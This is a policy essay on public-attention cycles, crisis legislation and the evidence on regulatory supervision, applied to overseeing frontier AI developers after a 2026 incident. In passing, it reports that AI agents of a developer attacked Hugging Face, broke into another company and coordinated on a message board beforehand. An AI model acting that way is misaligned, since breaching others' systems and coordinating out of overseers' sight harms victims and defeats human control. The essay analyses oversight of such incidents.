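The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how interest in a public problem rises and falls. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that Americans rarely concentrate on any domestic issue for long, even a very important one. He thought their sense of crisis depended less on changes in real conditions than on a regular five-stage cycle of alarm and boredom.

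1. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts are already worried, but most people have not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are once the public takes an interest.
2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic event makes people notice the problem, and politicians assure them that they can solve it quickly.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost. The arrangements that cause the problem often benefit millions of people, as cars cause smog and congestion but also let their owners travel.
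4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others are bored. By this time another problem is usually entering its second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

The last stage differs from the first because the government may have created new agencies and programmes while people were alarmed. Downs wrote that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded in 1964 for the War on Poverty. It was still running programmes in 1972, after poverty had faded as a central public issue.

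Later events weakened this example. Congress replaced the office with another agency in 1975 and abolished that agency in 1981. But several of the office's programmes had moved to other departments, and some still exist, including Head Start, which provides early education for poor children.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to meet three conditions. They hurt a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not exciting, or no longer so. Safety at frontier developers fits the first two conditions well, since very few people have yet suffered from a developer losing control of a model, and hundreds of millions use the products. It fits the third less well, because an AI agent breaking into another company is exciting news, and developers have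 had several such incidents to report since July.

Downs expected concern about the environment to fade more slowly than most, partly because people could see pollution, it threatened nearly everyone, and they could blame it on a few rich companies. People can also blame AI's dangers on a few rich companies, but they can't see most of what goes wrong inside those companies.

### What happened when researchers tested the cycle

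Downs relied on his own observations, without measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his account by counting how often the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. They found 2,071 cases, which they treated as signs of government attention because reorganising usually requires a law or a formal decision.

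Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. In environmental policy, 67 per cent of the changes came in the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood compared the peaks with answers from 79 Gallup polls that asked about the most important problem facing the country. In seven of the twelve areas they could compare, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four more it peaked in the decade after. This supports the idea that governments act while people are worried or soon afterwards, although data by decade can't show whether the delay was one year or nine.

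Peters and Hogwood also thought Downs was right that government stays more active after a peak than it was before. In five areas, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak, but the increase varied widely. In their table, defence organisations had 13 changes in the 1930s and an average of 49 per decade after the peak in the 1940s. Transport had about 20 changes per decade before its peak and 22 in the decade after. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five areas, had 16 changes in the 1930s and an average of about 16 per decade after the peak. Environmental policy, Downs's own example, peaked in the last decade of the data, so they could not test what followed.

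After a peak, the government spent more of its effort replacing existing organisations. In commerce, replacements made up 38 per cent of the changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood suggest that governments that do a great deal in a short time make mistakes and have to correct them later.

Researchers also found a limit to Downs's theory. Public attention to wars and energy crises does not fade in the way he described, because new events keep renewing it. People stayed interested in the Second World War, for example, while it was going on. If AI incidents continue, attention to them may follow the incidents more closely than it follows Downs's cycle.

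### Focusing events and short openings

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments take up some problems and ignore others. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his theory, which divides policymaking into three streams that mostly run separately. In the first, people draw attention to problems. In the second, specialists work out policies, often for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections and changes in public mood. A new policy becomes likely when somebody brings the three together during a "policy window", which is often brief.

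Public attention can fade before anyone has had time to write a good proposal, so it helps to have one ready, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan did. Broadband Breakfast traces their FRONTIER Act to a draft they released in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face gave people a vivid reason to want it.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem, and Thomas Birkland has studied these events in the most detail. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and looked for their effects over the following two years. Most of them changed which issues dominated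 debate in their field. They could also prompt interest groups to mobilise, with some trying to widen the debate and others to contain it.

Birkland later decided that his theory had been too mechanical. In a 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, he warns that an event need not change policy, and that people may disagree about what it means. Three of his cases show how this happens.

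Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. Congress did not set up the commission to investigate the attacks until more than a year later, so it chose its remedy before anyone had finished investigating what went wrong.

After school shootings, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of school funding, among other things. Congress mostly passed measures it had the constitutional power and political support to pass, such as harsher penalties and funding for school security. These laws covered only a small part of the public debate.

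A focusing event can easily get credit for a change that had already begun. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant melted part of a reactor's fuel but did no visible damage and apparently killed nobody. The industry told Congress that its back-up systems had worked. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones which found that the decline of American nuclear power was well under way five years before the accident, though many people believe the accident ended the industry's growth.

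The Hugging Face attack has more in common with Three Mile Island than with the other two cases. Nobody died, and the company responsible can point to how quickly it contained the damage once it knew. Birkland found that after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups kept naming the ship, while oil companies preferred to talk about oil spills in general. OpenAI made a similar argument when it replied to California's lawsuit that every major laboratory has the same problem. That may well be true, but it also turns a question about one company's decisions into one about an industry.

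Birkland describes supporters of change hurrying to act while the public is paying attention, and opponents trying to delay the change until people start thinking about the cost. How long opponents need to delay it varies a great deal.

| Event | Federal law that followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Patriot Act | About 6 weeks |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act | 8 months |
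| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act | 22 months |

These examples all led to laws, but many other events did not. Even some of these laws needed a second event to pass. The accounting bill that became Sarbanes–Oxley faced strong opposition until the telecoms company WorldCom admitted on 25 June 2002 that it had misstated billions of dollars of expenses. The Senate passed its version 97–0 less than three weeks later. Kingdon had noticed the same effect after two air disasters in 1978 and 1979. Two accidents close together are harder to dismiss as a fluke than one.

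### Whether to legislate during a crisis

If public attention fades quickly, legislators have to choose between acting before they understand a problem and waiting until the public has lost interest. The law professors John Coffee of Columbia and Roberta Romano of Yale have debated this choice in financial regulation.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight tightens after a crash and slackens as markets recover. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of interest groups to explain it. Investors seldom organise because they are numerous and each has fairly little at stake, while the few banks have a great deal at stake and lobby all the time. A crash makes investors angry enough to outweigh the banks' influence for a year or two. Afterwards the banks win exemptions, and regulators enforce the rules less strictly.

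Coffee concludes that reformers should pass strong laws while they can, even imperfect ones. If a law goes too far, the industry has the money and motivation to get it changed, but if it leaves a gap, investors will probably have to wait for the next crash to get it filled. Sarbanes–Oxley, for example, required outside auditors to check companies' internal financial controls. Small companies complained about the expense, the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed the requirement for them, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010 as part of Dodd–Frank, a law meant to tighten financial regulation.

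Romano thinks laws passed in response to crises are usually bad. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she argues that Congress enacted years-old proposals without asking whether they would have prevented the scandals that prompted the Act. For instance, the Act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited, although most of the studies Romano reviewed found no sign that such sales made audits worse. She also thinks bad laws are hard to remove, because Congress has little reason to return to a subject once the crisis is over. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), she proposes that major financial laws expire after a set number of years unless Congress reviews the evidence and renews them.

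Most of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act is still in force after more than twenty years, as Romano would expect, but the industry got one of the Act's most expensive requirements narrowed, as Coffee would expect.

For AI, Coffee's argument implies that Congress should use the present alarm to create an overseer with broad powers, and should fund it in a way that will last after public interest fades, such as through fees from developers. Romano's argument implies that any such law should have an end date. Her case is in one respect stronger for AI than for finance, because AI changes so fast that a computing threshold chosen in 2026 may cover the wrong models by 2030.

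Under Coffee's theory, an end date also has a serious drawback. Companies have to persuade Congress to act if they want to weaken a permanent law, but they can get rid of an expiring one just by persuading it to do nothing, perhaps in a quiet year when voters have forgotten why the law was passed. One compromise would be to let technical details such as thresholds and required tests expire, but keep the overseer's right to demand information. Similarly, California's SB 53 has no end date but requires state officials to recommend updates to its main definitions every year.

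Neither professor's account fits SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act particularly well, because legislatures passed both in 2025, before any incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Legislators sometimes act without a crisis, at least in states where someone has spent years preparing a bill.

### When publicity changes other companies' behaviour

Even without a new law, public attention might lead companies to behave better to avoid embarrassment. The best evidence comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations, in most regions when the penalties reached $40,000.

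The economist Matthew Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* to measure the effect of publicity. A factory fined $41,000 is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but OSHA would normally publicise only the larger fine. Johnson therefore compared the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff with those of workplaces just below it. If the neighbours of the publicised workplaces later behaved better, the press release was probably the reason.

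A press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations in later inspections of workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the one it named. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers worried mainly about how their own workers would react.

This gives some support to the view that occasional publicity can be enough. Most of the public never saw these press releases, and those who did had no need to remember them for years, because it was enough that employers noticed. Frontier developers compete hard for a small number of skilled researchers, so they too have reason to worry about what their staff think.

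But OSHA could issue a press release only after an inspector had gone into a workplace and found the violations. The publicity made these inspections far more effective. OSHA also kept issuing press releases year after year, so employers could expect that the next one might be about them. Publicity would also reach fewer companies in frontier AI. A press release about one factory can reach dozens of similar factories nearby, while a report about one AI developer would be a warning to fewer than ten others.

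Another limit is that publicity may influence a company's promises more than the details, which mostly specialists read. In 2026, the outcry over the Hugging Face attack helped to produce promises from Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside assessors, but OpenAI then agreed to narrower terms than it had promised. A better explanation than fading interest is that most people can tell whether a company has promised to let assessors in, but not whether a contract lets them read the right documents. Fading interest explains this less well because OpenAI announced the terms on 16 November, the day California sued it and less than two weeks after an election in which AI had been a major issue.

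### What the surge of 2023 left behind

One wave of public alarm about AI had already followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The next spring, many researchers and executives signed public warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing powerful models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 181 AI-related bills in Congress that year, up from 88 the year before. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI.

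Congress passed no general law on frontier AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. That May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws.

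Up to this point, the story looks much like Downs's cycle, with enthusiasm in Washington giving way to worry about what regulation would cost. His remark about institutions also holds up fairly well. UK AISI, which the British government founded in November 2023, is still testing models. The American equivalent, founded the same month, survived the change of president, though its new name omits the word "safety". The European Union agreed on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in late 2023 and has been enforcing them since August 2026.

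The main loss in the United States was the reporting requirement, which would have given officials something close to continuous monitoring. It depended on an order that the next president could quickly cancel, so supporters of supervision have good reason to prefer a statute.

The public did not lose interest in the way Downs would have predicted. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 47 per cent in 2025. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws.

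Pew's figures are imperfect evidence of attention, because people can tell a pollster that AI worries them without having thought about it all year. They also measure concern about AI in general, including jobs, schools and fake videos. Still, interest persisted for two years after the first surge, while the federal government became less willing to regulate. In this case public concern lasted long enough, but Congress did not act on it.

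### Since July 2026

AI had become a national election issue by the first week of November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an NBC exit poll in which more than half said that these subjects had weighed heavily in their vote. Public attention to AI had therefore not collapsed about 15 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

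The pollsters asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter whose electricity bill had gone up because of a new data centre could have given the same answer as one who feared that AI agents might escape human control. We can't tell from the 56 per cent how many voters were thinking about developers' safety practices.

The other evidence suggests that data centres accounted for much of the public's attention. According to Crowell & Moring, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect other electricity customers from some of the costs of powering data centres. Bills on the safety of frontier models had not got as far. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act but did not yet have the agreement of Obernolte, her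 Republican co-author.

Downs's three conditions help explain the difference. People who live near a data centre can see and hear it, and those who pay more for electricity get a reminder every month, so their concern can last without news coverage. Concern about what happens inside a developer depends much more on someone revealing an incident, so it is more likely to fade if no new incident comes to light for a year.

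Opposition to data centres and concern about AI safety can reinforce each other, though. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan by campaigning against local data centres, also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from the same state, wants an independent AI safety agency. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will join the House in January. Some politicians elected partly because of anger about data centres may spend the next two years working on AI safety.

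Counting bills gives an even less reliable picture than the exit polls. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI by mid-September, but some were meant to help the industry grow. One member can introduce a bill in a day, and it may attract some favourable coverage even if it goes no further. For example, Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers went to a committee in May 2025, and a broader package that would also protect them followed in April 2026, but Broadband Breakfast reports that by late November neither had reached a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. None of the main bills on frontier safety had become law.

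Counts of news stories and hearings are hard to interpret for a different reason. In November much of the coverage of AI policy concerned a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and the government's approval of chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify to House and Senate committees in early December. A simple count of stories or hearings about AI would show strong interest that month, though much of it had little to do with whether developers can control their models. Downs thought one issue fades partly because another replaces it, and an AI issue can be replaced by another AI issue as well as by something unrelated to AI.

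The election may matter more than any of these measures because it changed who controls the committees. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about how many subpoenas they planned to issue. Lau and colleagues list developers' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects the new majority intends to examine, along with chips, data centres, surveillance, Starlink and the White House's links to the industry. A committee with subpoena power can keep asking questions after the public has stopped, but its time is limited, and AI safety will have to compete with many other subjects.

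Passing laws will be harder. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so the Democrats would need up to 31 votes from outside their party in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. The electricity bill got 73 votes, so this is possible when both parties' voters have the same complaint.

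More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Its members would use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what had happened and advise Congress on what to do. This is close to a fire brigade in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to answer its questions. A select committee could have that power. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, has not ruled one out, but according to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

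The record since July is short. Only 133 days passed between OpenAI's disclosure and 1 December, while Congress took about eight months to respond to Enron and nearly two years to respond to Lehman Brothers. Birkland's two-year period for judging the effects of a focusing event would run until July 2028. A fair test would also need a poll that repeats the same question, such as Gallup's about the country's most important problem, and counts answers about developers' safety separately from answers about data centres. New incidents will complicate even that test, since they could keep attention high without showing that it would have lasted through a quiet period.

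## Does continuous supervision prevent harm, and what does it cost?

A permanent supervisor would keep working through a quiet period, even if voters lost interest. That is useful only if supervision prevents harm, which is hard to show because prevented accidents can't be counted. Officials also spend the most time on the companies that worry them, so a closely supervised company can look worse than a neglected one even if supervision is helping. Nobody has tested continuous supervision on an AI developer, but economists have found a few cases in other industries where how much attention officials gave a company depended largely on geography, an office move or a lottery.

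### Banks that got more attention, and thrifts that lost it

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the fact that the Federal Reserve's twelve districts have kept the same boundaries since 1913, while the banks inside them have grown, shrunk and merged. In December 2014 the largest banking company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. Whether a medium-sized bank is among the largest in its district therefore depends on where it has its headquarters. According to time sheets from 2006 to 2014, supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on a district's top banks (roughly the largest five) as the banks' size, complexity and condition would predict.

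Hirtle and colleagues compared these top banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The share of bad loans was roughly 15–25 per cent lower at the top banks. They also estimated that 20 per cent more supervisory hours was associated with 9–10 per cent less volatility in a bank's earnings. The closely supervised banks were just as profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) add that the differences appear mainly in recessions, so someone evaluating supervision during a boom might conclude it was a waste of money.

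The researchers could count supervisors' hours but not judge how well they used them. A bank that dominates its region may also be safer for other reasons, such as loyal customers, which the researchers could not completely rule out. The comparison excluded the very largest banks because no similar bank ranked lower in another region. Those banks have the large permanent supervisory teams that supporters of AI supervision want to copy. All three researchers worked for the New York Fed, which supervises banks itself.

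A harsher test came when one region lost most of its supervision staff. In September 1983 the regional Federal Home Loan Bank, which supervised savings and loan associations ("thrifts") in Texas and four nearby states, moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. It offered its staff little help with relocating, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that this left two field agents to divide almost 500 thrifts between them. The move had nothing to do with the thrifts' condition, and the rules stayed the same, so comparing them with thrifts in other districts should show the effect of losing supervisors.

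Over the next two years, the thrifts in the district put more into risky property investments. By the end of 1985 the extra amount had reached more than 7 per cent of their assets, when the average thrift had capital of only about 3.5 per cent of assets to absorb losses. They also grew 15–21 per cent faster than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital improved slightly relative to other thrifts, but only because they used more accounting devices. Excluding these, it fell by about 1 per cent of assets. Anyone who relied on their regular reports would have thought they were becoming safer.

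In early 1986 the other districts sent 250 staff to help for six weeks. The extra risk stopped growing when the staff arrived, although they knew little about the individual thrifts. Officials made more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice, largely because of what the staff found.

Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern in Arkansas, which produced little oil, when they compared it with neighbouring Missouri. This is evidence against the Texas oil boom and bust as the explanation. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, did not take on extra risk. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of $5.4 billion, though they call this a naive calculation.

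This is good evidence that removing supervisors can be dangerous, but the thrifts were unusually tempted to take risks. New laws had recently allowed them to make kinds of loans they did not understand, and federal insurance gave their depositors little reason to care about the risk. Supervision may achieve less at a company that already has strong reasons to be careful.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

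Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some businesses in dangerous industries at random for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones, and Levine described the results to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). The inspected businesses had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or a business's chance of survival.

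Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but a US Department of Labor review rated its evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list Cal/OSHA had used for its lottery, so they had to pick the comparison businesses themselves.

The same team later studied a federal programme in which they knew which workplaces a lottery had selected for inspection and which it had not. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces. An inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by about 4 per cent over four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher estimate of 9 per cent, or 2.4 injuries over five years.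 The estimates probably differ partly because inspectors visited 24 per cent of the unselected workplaces within the next three years anyway, and the lower estimate does not adjust for this. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per injury avoided on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the lower one. Both seem good value, though neither figure includes what employers spent on improvements.

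Extra inspections did much less in India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues persuaded an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some industrial plants and to choose the extra visits at random. The plants improved their compliance only slightly. Officials had previously used their own judgement, visiting half of the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that an inspection chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though officials had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

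The American results conflict less with the Indian ones than they first appear to. The federal lottery included only workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, so even randomly assigned inspections went to dangerous workplaces. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing more carefully among these workplaces.

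Choosing inspections well therefore seems to matter more than making many of them. A government with only a few AI developers to supervise can watch all of them, but its supervisors still have to decide which agents, teams or training runs to examine closely. Routine reports can help them decide, but they also need the freedom to follow up on those reports. The Indian study is clearer evidence for giving officials that freedom than for keeping them in constant contact with a company.

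### Two failures under supervision

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology start-ups, collapsed in March 2023 while the Federal Reserve was supervising it. Its assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when the state regulator closed the bank.

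Fed examiners had noticed many of SVB's weaknesses. As Hirtle and colleagues explain, examiners usually respond to a weakness with a confidential notice telling the bank to fix it, and can later escalate to public orders, fines or limits on growth. SVB had 31 such findings outstanding when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had criticised its planning for a loss of deposits in 2021 and its management in 2022. SVB had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017, and in 2022 it got back within them by changing the assumptions in its model. Fed staff then spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement that would have required improvements, and had not finished it when the bank failed.

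Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led its review of the collapse. His team blamed SVB's managers first, but also concluded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems as it grew and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. They thought looser rules had contributed. A 2018 law had raised the size at which banks automatically faced stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the Fed had relaxed its own rules the next year, much as Coffee's theory of regulation after a crisis predicts. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting.

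Randal Quarles, who had Barr's job when the Fed relaxed its rules, rejected this criticism of his policies. An agency's review of itself deserves some suspicion, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, also found that regulators had identified SVB's weaknesses and failed to escalate in time.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at the plant. The GAO later reported that they had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised how important these were or fully passed them on. The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer,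 and so inspected it less and asked it fewer questions.

The NRC had another chance to act in late 2001. After operators found cracks at similar plants, it asked the most vulnerable ones to inspect their reactor lids by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a shutdown already planned for spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency compromised by letting it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that employees had given the NRC false information about the lid.

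These two cases cannot show how often supervision fails, because problems that inspectors catch in time rarely become well known. The statistical studies are a better guide. But more frequent reports would probably not have saved SVB, where examiners already had enough information and were slow to use their powers. At Davis-Besse, a visitor who understood corrosion might have achieved more in a day than the resident inspectors did in years. The OpenAI staff who saw agents using a message board before the Hugging Face attack were in much the same position as those inspectors.

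One way to make officials act is to decide beforehand when they must. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. An AI supervisor could similarly have a rule that bars a developer from giving its agents new permissions while a serious finding has been open for more than 30 days. Since 1991, American law has automatically restricted banks whose capital falls below certain levels. SVB did not trigger these restrictions before it failed, because the rules let it leave most of its bond losses out of its reported capital. Automatic rules fail when they depend on the wrong number, so supervisors would still have to use their judgement.

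Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. For someone supervising AI developers, this would be a more useful measure than the number of problems they record. The count for SVB would have been low.

### Capture, leaks and delay

Regulatory capture can happen in two ways. Some officials hope to work for the company they supervise and don't want to make enemies there. Others gradually come to see things as the company does, particularly if they like and admire its staff. In 2009 the New York Fed asked Columbia professor David Beim to examine its supervision of banks, and one employee told him that within three weeks on the job they had seen capture set in.

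Agencies can rotate supervisors between companies, make them wait before joining one, and have them work off site more. They can also ask outsiders to review supervisors' judgements or appoint a colleague to argue the opposite case. But a supervisor who moves takes her knowledge of the company with her, and a long waiting period deters good applicants. Another remedy is to give two agencies overlapping responsibility. Kandrac and Schlusche cite research by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues in which banks with a lenient supervisor delayed correcting problems until a stricter one arrived. A second agency can evidently make up for a weak one, though the bank may get extra time before it has to act.

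Incident reviewers can be captured too. They may want a job at the company, or may be lenient in the hope of being invited back. But someone who visits for six days has little time to become attached to anyone, so growing too close to staff is mainly a problem for continuous supervisors.

Supervisors also depend on what a company shows them. The thrifts presented flattering accounts, and FirstEnergy made false statements. Reviewers who arrive after an incident have this problem at least as badly. OpenAI chose the first transcripts that its outside investigators read, and the investigators had to find the gaps within days. A continuous supervisor can compare this month's explanation with last month's, or ask a different engineer the same question.

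It will be hard to hire people who know which questions to ask. Most American civil servants on the general pay scale cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. Congress could let an AI agency pay more, as it does with the bank regulators, but the agency would still not match the companies' salaries. It might not have to, because an official can judge whether an engineer's answer makes sense without being able to do the engineer's job. An incident review board needs equally good people but fewer of them, and can borrow them for a few weeks at a time.

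Every outsider with access to a developer's sensitive material gives thieves another person to target. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that intruders had read its officials' emails, including highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. If an AI supervisor were breached in the same way, thieves might get a list of unfixed weaknesses at every frontier developer. Supervisors could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive material only on the developers' own computers. Incident reviewers may see equally dangerous material, but usually from one company and for a shorter time. Security is therefore a stronger objection to continuous supervision than to incident review.

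The supervisor's mandate may also grow. Legislators tend to give new duties to existing agencies, and one created to prevent catastrophes could soon be dealing with copyright and political bias. Some critics think a similar loss of focus contributed to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. They argue that examiners spent too much effort on faults in the bank's procedures and too little on the large losses it would suffer if interest rates rose. The law can assign other subjects to other agencies, though a later legislature may change that. Incident review is less likely to lose focus because each inquiry has a particular event to explain.

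The evidence on whether supervision delays useful work is mixed. The closely supervised banks and the inspected workplaces in the American studies did not grow noticeably more slowly. But most of the earlier research that Hirtle and colleagues mention found that tougher supervisory standards went with slower growth in lending or stricter conditions for borrowers. That research is closer to a supervisor telling a developer to wait. A delay of a few weeks could hurt a developer whose competitors release new models every few months, and if the model would have helped doctors, the delay would also hurt their patients. Accidents cause delays too. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, and the repair would probably have taken much less time if the leak had been caught in the late 1990s.

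Supervisors might also use their discretion arbitrarily, for instance by favouring a company whose executives praise the government. Wills concedes in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that supervisors sometimes have real power with limited accountability, though he thinks they often use it well. The Indian study gives some support for letting officials choose where to look, but it did not test whether they should also choose what to order. A law could let supervisors ask for almost anything but require them to give written reasons for any order, and let the company challenge that order in court. Review after an incident also involves plenty of discretion. California's Attorney General chose to sue OpenAI rather than one of its competitors, and a judge may have to decide whether OpenAI committed dozens of violations or millions.

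### How much harm supervision would have to prevent

Whether supervision is worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevents. Let *C* be its cost per year, *f* the number of serious failures there would be each year without it, *p* the chance that supervisors catch a failure early enough to prevent the loss, and *L* the size of that loss. Supervision is worth paying for if

*f* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

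Suppose five developers each have 20 supervisors, and each supervisor costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and support. Then *C* is $40 million a year (5 × 20 × 400,000). If supervisors have a 20 per cent chance of preventing a $1 billion loss, they save an average of $200 million for each failure that would happen without them. They break even if one such failure would happen every five years (40 ÷ 200 = 0.2 a year). All of these inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured *f*, *p* or *L* for frontier AI.

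The result changes enormously with the size of the loss.

| Loss from one failure | Failures needed to break even | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20 a year | 18 days |
| $100 million | 2 a year | 6 months |
| $1 billion | 0.2 a year | 5 years |
| $100 billion | 0.002 a year | 500 years |
| $1,000 billion | 0.0002 a year | 5,000 years |

Doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *L*. But *p* probably lies between 5 and 50 per cent, a tenfold range, while the losses in the table differ by a factor of 100,000, so the result depends mainly on the size of the loss. If the attack on Hugging Face did $10 million of damage, there would have to be 20 such attacks a year to justify the cost of the supervisors. People who think AI developers will never cause anything much worse have good reason to prefer cheaper oversight. Those who see even a 1 in 1,000 chance each year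 of a trillion-dollar disaster should consider supervision well worth $40 million, since it would save an average of $200 million a year (0.001 × 0.2 × $1,000 billion).

Almost any spending on supervision can be justified if the imagined disaster is big enough, so it helps to compare full supervision with a cheaper alternative. Suppose incident reports and a few embedded assessors would cost $5 million a year and catch 15 per cent of failures, and full supervision would catch another 5 per cent for an extra $35 million a year. If each failure caused a loss of $1 billion, full supervision would save an extra $50 million per failure on average. The extra money would be worth spending only if there were at least 0.7 failures a year (35 ÷ 50), or about two every three years.

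The $40 million also leaves out what supervision costs the companies. If paperwork and delays cost each developer $50 million a year, the total rises to $290 million, and supervision breaks even at about three failures every two years. Supervisors' salaries would then be a small part of the total, so reducing delays could save far more than cutting salaries.

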